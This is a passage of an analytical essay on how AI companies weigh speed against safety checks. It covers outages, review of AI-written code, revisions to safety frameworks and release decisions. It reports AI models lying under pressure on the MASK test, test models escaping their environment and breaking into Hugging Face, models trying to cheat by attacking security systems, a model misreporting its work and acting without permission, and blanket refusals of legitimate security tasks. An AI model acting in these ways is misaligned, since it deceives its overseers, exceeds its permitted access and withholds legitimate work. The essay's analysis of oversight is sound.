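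Most of the other outages would probably have happened at a company of the same size that wasn't growing. OpenAI traced more than two hours of trouble on 2 June to a configuration change that made one service open connections repeatedly, using up capacity shared with other services. On 14 July another change sent too much traffic to a small group of servers, and OpenAI needed 40 minutes to recover. According to OpenAI, engineers removed a faulty configuration on 25 July, but an automatic system reinstalled it and caused a second outage about an hour and a half after the first ended. OpenAI said the outage of 23 July, which lasted nearly seven hours, began with a mistake by an outside network provider.

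Other companies' reports are shorter but similar. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes about two hours of trouble in January to mismatched settings. Its *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) cites a slow internal network but doesn't explain why it slowed. xAI's *grok-4-1-fast unstable* (2026) implies that malicious requests caused a 47-minute disruption in February. DrDroid's *xAI Status* lists "Grok 4 capacity issues" on 11 July 2025, within days of that model's release.

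Companies that aren't growing quickly can also have long outages. Microsoft's staff is not doubling every eight months, but a fault there caused many requests through Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 to fail over more than 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026.

So growth was more often a contributing factor than the direct cause of outages. It used up spare capacity, which helped turn small faults into outages. It may also have rushed the engineers who made the faulty changes, or left them knowing too little about older systems. Post-mortems don't show whether it did, because companies don't publish each engineer's tenure or how much other work was due that week.

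### More code from each engineer

Anthropic said in its filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A company's code output can therefore outgrow its procedures even if its headcount stays the same.

A 45-fold increase in about two years means code per engineer doubled about every four and a half months. If the number of engineers also doubled every 8.4 months, like the staff as a whole, total output doubled about every three months. By the same reasoning used for employee tenure, half of all the code written at the company would then be less than three months old, so the median age of the code would be lower than the median tenure of the staff.

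Code still needs someone to check it. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing her colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45 hours a day. Most of that code must now get a faster review, an automated review, or no review.

But 45 times as much code doesn't mean the products change 45 times as fast. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, and matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

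Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the increase was smaller at each stage closer to the finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and issued 1.3 times as many releases.

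Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights,

finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

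where both inputs start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

These results suggest that AI tools speed up shipping much less than they speed up programming. They are weak evidence about breakage, because Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months after release.

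Human review slows releases but catches mistakes, and a company in a hurry can relax it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The paper examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues' output to account for company-wide trends.

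Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so AI may not have caused all of the increase, and the preferred estimate of its effect is a more cautious 1.46-fold. The changes also got larger, which is evidence that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

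This is the clearest evidence so far that checks weaken under pressure of work, as Rasmussen's account would predict. It only partly fits the idea that nobody decides to weaken them, because the company deliberately introduced automatic approval for some changes.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, so the average change was apparently no more likely to need undoing. But users are affected by the total number of faults, and if the failure rate stays the same, three times as many changes produce three times as many failures. At this company, reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold in the same estimate.

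Counting reversals also misses faults that take a long time to find. He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes within 7 and 14 days of an AI-written change and found none. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, so even the 14-day window would have missed it. The study suggests that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual decline.

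Neither study covers a frontier AI company. He and colleagues followed a business that buys AI tools, where the amount of output to review doubled, while Anthropic reports a 45-fold increase in code. Demirer and colleagues did not separate employees of AI companies from other developers, and their data leave out much of the software that companies build for internal use. A frontier company may have better review tools than either group, but it also has far more code to review.

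Better models may relieve some of this pressure. After finding the Claude Code bug, Anthropic had two versions of its Opus model review the faulty changes. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it when given the related code. This test was easier than everyday review because the engineers already knew which changes to check.

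## What the companies say about speed and harm

Outsiders rarely learn a company's rules for reviewing code, but AI companies have published rules for their most capable models, and their leaders often talk publicly about speed. These statements can't prove how a company behaves, as Facebook's change of slogan showed, but an employee can quote a public promise to an impatient manager.

### What the leaders say

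Google DeepMind rejects the motto most plainly. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. A slower race would have suited him then, because ChatGPT had just become very popular and Google had no rival chatbot on the market. He rejected the motto by name again in September 2025, when Google was selling Gemini and had more to gain from speed.

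OpenAI defends iterative deployment, arguing that no company can foresee in a laboratory everything that millions of people will do with a model. It says some faults will appear only in use and are better found in today's weaker models than in stronger ones later, so that the company can build each lesson into the next model's safeguards. It also argues that small steps give schools, employers and lawmakers time to adapt, which one sudden leap would not. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI (2023) credited the approach with improving its "technical and procedural safety infrastructure".

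OpenAI's argument is better than Facebook's. OpenAI accepts frequent faults while each one does little harm, so that it can make faults rarer before they become more harmful. This works only if dangers first appear in a mild form.

Critics object that OpenAI gets revenue and knowledge from releasing early models, while a user harmed by one gains little from a safer successor. Hassabis made a similar point to Time, warning that the public are the guinea pigs. OpenAI can reply that keeping models secret until they are powerful would expose people to greater danger later. That is a reason to test outside the laboratory, but a company can do so with volunteers before it releases a model to everyone. OpenAI planned to do this in September 2026, offering the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model first to a small group of testers.

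Iterative deployment also does not address harm that happens before release. In 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that building and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable.

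Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means adopting a responsible practice and using market pressure to make competitors copy it, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

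There is some evidence that competitors copy safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But sixteen companies had promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so governments deserve some of the credit.

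Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Some critics think this acceleration is the much larger effect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk has called for a slower pace. But of their companies, xAI and Meta, only Meta has promised in its written rules to stop development in some circumstances.

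### How a framework turns a norm into a rule

The norm "be careful" is too vague for anyone to be caught breaking it. A safety framework makes it more definite by specifying a danger, a test for it, and a threshold at which the company must add a safeguard or stop. OpenAI's September 2026 assessment of Astra, made while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still applied, shows how this works.

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Cybersecurity is one of three areas it tracks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

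- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first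 Critical model.

Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused many workloads until they met stricter security rules, and began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

OpenAI then concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a three in five chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that block dangerous requests.

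But OpenAI sets no figure for "sufficiently". The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version required no particular level of assurance for its safeguards, so they were not much of a commitment.

The company also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him and adds that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Even so, the arrangement is poor because the people who interpret the test also lose out if there is a delay.

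### Anthropic makes its promise conditional

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had loosened some details by then. In October 2024, it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

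In May 2025, the same month it first put its ASL-3 security standard into use, Anthropic stopped requiring the standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. Its staff has more than doubled since then, which weakens this reasoning.

Anthropic made a large change to its policy on 24 February 2026. It now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

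Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in certain cases, but only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or could plausibly double the rate of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools.

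| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |
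| Too little evidence to tell | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. If four competitors were close and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 41% (0.8⁴). The promise is weakest in a close race with careless rivals, when employees may find it hardest to argue for a delay.

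Anthropic made clear in an April revision that it can still pause voluntarily. It did so in November, delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That is real restraint, but the rules leave pausing optional, so employees can't hold managers to it.

Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and cites two researchers who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. These points are a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but they also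 mean the original promise was weaker than many readers had thought.

The rewrite also added some checks. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. If the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risks with those that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve.

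Anthropic has since narrowed one of these checks, partly because of "the company's ongoing growth". Until July 2026, its rules gave all staff with regular clearance the complete risk reports. The rules now guarantee them to only 200 people, and the others get a version with a few passages removed. Two hundred people would have been about a fifth of the staff at the end of 2024 but were less than 4% in September 2026. Limiting access to secrets is sensible in a company with many recent recruits, but it also leaves fewer people who can spot a misleading omission.

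### OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their rules

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion may need a response from society as a whole but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part.

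The same revision let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to competitive pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

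A reasonable argument for this clause is that withholding dangerous help from criminals prevents less harm if they can already get it from another model. But withholding it still prevents some harm, because a second model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at part of the task. And a company that only has to be more careful than its worst competitor could lower its standards a lot.

OpenAI has more recently been tightening its rules. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because of Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

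OpenAI had not classed that model as Critical, so the framework's strictest development rules did not apply to it. A threshold is little help if a model causes harm before the company realises the model is near it. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning or testing, whether or not the model is Critical.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI went further and argued that every frontier reinforcement-learning run should need structured safety documentation before it continues. It described a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument the nuclear industry uses, as a goal. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI started making them only after its model had broken into someone else's systems.

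Google DeepMind has mostly added to its rules. In May 2024 they covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in a database of AI policies. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. By September 2025 the framework also covered harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped a similar category, persuasion, five months earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to match its precautions to the severity of each risk.

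In April 2026, DeepMind introduced lower thresholds that trigger an assessment before a model becomes critically dangerous. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This contrasts with Anthropic's decision about insiders the year before. But DeepMind says its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, as ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* notes. Gallagher's general complaint also applies to DeepMind, which writes its own rules and has an internal body decide whether a model has met them.

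### What Meta and xAI have written

Meta writes in its framework that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. This is one of the firmest statements in any of these documents, but the threshold depends on how far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold, so Meta would not need a clause like OpenAI's to allow for competitors. Meta's open-weight releases could also make a mistake harder to correct.

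xAI's wording is looser. Its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". It does contain one unusually clear rule, which bars xAI from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders can check a number like that far more easily than they can judge whether a risk is "sufficiently" small, but 50% is a very generous limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits xAI with conditions for stopping a release. Of the five companies, it is the only one without conditions for stopping development.

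### What the law makes binding

These documents began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its published rules can also be breaking the law. But each company writes its own rules and can revise them, so the law does much more to discourage companies from breaking their rules than from writing weak ones.

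Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal promises from their more detailed voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy should focus on the most important measures rather than cover every legal duty. That reason is practical, but the separation means a company could abandon one of its best-known promises without breaking SB 53.

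The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue for the year to September 2026.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that follow it are expected to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This partly restores a commitment that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, to prepare tests for the next safety level in advance. European rules seem to have affected OpenAI too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for harmful manipulation, which is close to the category that OpenAI dropped from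 its voluntary framework. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance with the Act in another way.

### The promises compared

Most of these promises concern catastrophes. Most of the thresholds would not cover someone harmed after months of talking with a flattering chatbot, although such cases are central to the charge that AI companies move fast and break things. The table lists what each company has promised on the four questions about speed and checks.

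| Company | Will it finish its checks before release? | Does it accept harm to others? | Is repair after release the main remedy? | Which wins, speed or the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | It must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks | No: it promises protections against known weapons risks while a model is in use | The check, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals have strong safeguards |
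| OpenAI | Yes, for models that reach the High threshold | It will "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Partly: it learns from use, but severe risks need safeguards first | The check, though it may adjust the requirements if a rival is careless |
| Google DeepMind | Yes: an internal body must approve a safety case before broad release | It decides explicitly which risks are acceptable | No: it promises to act before a model reaches a critical threshold | The check, with conditions for stopping release and development |
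| Meta | It promises tests for catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological risks | The threshold depends on harm that its model would uniquely enable | No clear promise, and it cannot recall open weights | The check, if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | It sets a limit on dishonesty but no clear timetable for testing | No clear promise | No clear promise | The check can stop a release, but there is no promise to stop development |

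## Release decisions checked against written commitments

A company's written promises are easy to keep until a worrying test result arrives just before a launch. Since 2025, enough conflicts between promises and launch plans have become public to compare what several companies promised with what they did. In some cases the company launched anyway, and in others it delayed or cancelled the model. A delay is not always a sign of caution, because companies also hold models back when they lack the processors to run them or expect them to sell badly.

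### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's case is the easiest to check because its rule was a number. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK its criterion for deploying a system.

MASK measures how often a model lies, and it doesn't count sincere mistakes as lies. Testers give the model a reason to lie and record its answer, then ask in a neutral setting what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

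Six days after the framework came out, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the new programming model.

Gallagher wrote that xAI justified the release by saying that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The card's wording is slightly different and doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote there that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It said it ran the test because people could still use the model for general chat. It thought the high rate might come partly from safety training that had taught the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent.

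xAI had a better defence available. Its framework allowed that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. But xAI did not invoke this clause in the card or weigh any benefits. The Information reported that xAI had broken its own policy and credited the discovery to the watchdog AI Lab Watch, whose head, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". That is only half fair, since xAI published the score itself.

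Dishonesty is a serious fault in a coding agent, because programmers rely on its account of what it changed and tested. The breach could therefore have done harm even if the rule was a poor one, as the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued. The essay objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, which may be right. xAI seems to have come to agree that dishonesty matters in coding, since by July 2026 it was testing whether its models claimed to have done programming work they had not done. Microsoft offered the coding model to its cloud customers but found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated and offered directly, according to Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1*.

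The coding model may not have been the only one over the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. Willison notes that the same weights serve both modes, so xAI broke the rule again if the limit applied to each mode. Later models scored much lower, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) show. (Gallagher calls the figure for Grok 4.1 an honesty rate, but she also describes it as just below the threshold, so she presumably meant dishonesty.)

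| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK | xAI |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | xAI |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK | Microsoft |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK | Microsoft |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | Gallagher |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | xAI |
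| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | xAI |

xAI kept its limit on MASK for ten months after breaching it. The limit was still in the framework's 30 December version, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with California's SB 53, so another breach in the first half of 2026 could have been illegal. On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical thresholds, for MASK or anything else. Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, it described MASK as a release indicator, not a pass/fail test.

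Grok 4.20 had easily met the old limit, so xAI probably didn't drop it to get a failing model released. The new scoring is also defensible. It no longer counts obvious role play as lying, and a model that plays a dishonest salesman on request isn't deceiving anyone. But the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, and outsiders no longer have a number to hold xAI to. The new framework adds a broader promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if xAI itself judges the model's systemic risks acceptable.

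### Late reports and shorter tests

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other leading companies promised to be open about their models' abilities and how they had assessed the risks, as Fortune (2025) noted. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI then missed its own 10 May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company released Grok 4 in July without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, almost five weeks after Nolan's article.

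Google was also late, publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it released the model on 25 March 2025. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public was already using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That is a reasonable excuse for skipping tests of dangerous abilities that stronger models had already undergone, but not for skipping tests of honesty or resistance to misuse, which can get worse in a weaker model. For example, Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area xAI measured, but it lied far more often.

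The *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation can speed up tests that already exist, but it does less to find dangers that nobody has written a test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

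This is the closest thing to a public record of how long a frontier company's checks took before and after it grew. It fits Rasmussen's prediction that checks shrink under pressure. However, the evidence is two data points from anonymous sources, and the drop between them is too steep to look like gradual drift.

Developers now tend to publish reports on their models sooner. SB 53 requires them to publish one by the time they deploy a new frontier model. xAI still seems to have been late with Grok 4.5, which launched on 9 July 2026 without a model card, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). But xAI published the card within five days, compared with more than a month for Grok 4.

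Arguments in 2026 have been more about what the rules require. Gallagher describes two from February. In one, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, which should have triggered safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI released the model but acknowledged in the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods. Mowshowitz and Adler both concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for such independence, so under its interpretation it would be hard to know when the safeguards were required.

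The second dispute concerned Google's Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. The version of 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations therefore applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this model all along. Google said that it had carried out additional safety evaluations before the launch, but it did not publish them.

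### Open weights and Claude Mythos Preview

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, days before its planned launch. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that this was the second postponement and that he said the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Caution makes sense for a release that can't be recalled, but OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait. The Chinese company Moonshot had released a strong open-weight model the day before Altman's announcement, and OpenAI would not have wanted to look worse.

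In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This restriction lasted longer and affected a much more powerful model. Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and written working attacks without human guidance, some for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

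Anthropic could presumably have released Mythos without breaking the rules in its own framework. The framework's promise to delay concerns models that could take over AI research or greatly speed it up, whereas the danger from Mythos was hacking.

A shortage of processors is a plausible alternative explanation. Anthropic was rationing Claude that April, and opening a large new model to everyone would have worsened the shortage. In May it rented the entire Colossus data centre, and in June it released a version of Mythos to the public.

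A shortage of processors explains the timing better than it explains what Anthropic released. If processors had been the only problem, the company could have set a high price or tight limits, then released the same model once it had capacity. Instead it released a safer version, Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

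A competitor's tests also support the safety explanation. When xAI compared models on CyberGym, which tests whether they can reproduce known software flaws and build attacks, it scored Claude Opus 4.8 at zero because Anthropic's models refused every task. Refusing so broadly costs Anthropic business because engineers often need to reproduce a flaw to fix it, and they will have to use another company's model.

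Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for a company about to go public. That could explain why Anthropic talked about Mythos so much, but not why it turned away customers. Safety was probably the main reason for the restriction, which cost Anthropic less revenue because the shortage had left it little spare capacity to sell. The US government was stricter than Anthropic. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security.

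### OpenAI's pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company stopped some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It kept some larger reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

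OpenAI's framework partly explains the two-week stop, because the company suspected by 7 August that Astra was a Critical model. But Astra had no part in the break-in, so the stop was at least partly a response to an accident. That makes it weaker evidence of caution than a check that prevented the break-in would have been.

Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if models' abilities were outpacing safety and alignment work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Four senior people who worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought that more researchers would have followed without a pause. The company was expected to go public, and another break-in would have frightened investors. These pressures suggest that staff and investors can sometimes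 push a company towards caution.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during testing, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. But days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards it described. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's decision a positive sign. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period.

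OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the company announced that it was slowing the model down. OpenAI had never published an original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the safety work delayed the release.

The best evidence for the release came from a test modelled on the break-in. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it can't rule out rare misbehaviour. For example, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 tests without misbehaving (0.97¹⁰⁰).

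Astra behaved better in tests but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI was relying on such monitoring as a second layer of defence. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the wider monitoring but objected to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of mundane tasks. Three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

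Overall, OpenAI followed its procedure for Astra, but the procedure lets the company decide when the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI made that decision in less than a month.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a more costly decision later that month, when it scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *The Wall Street Journal*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

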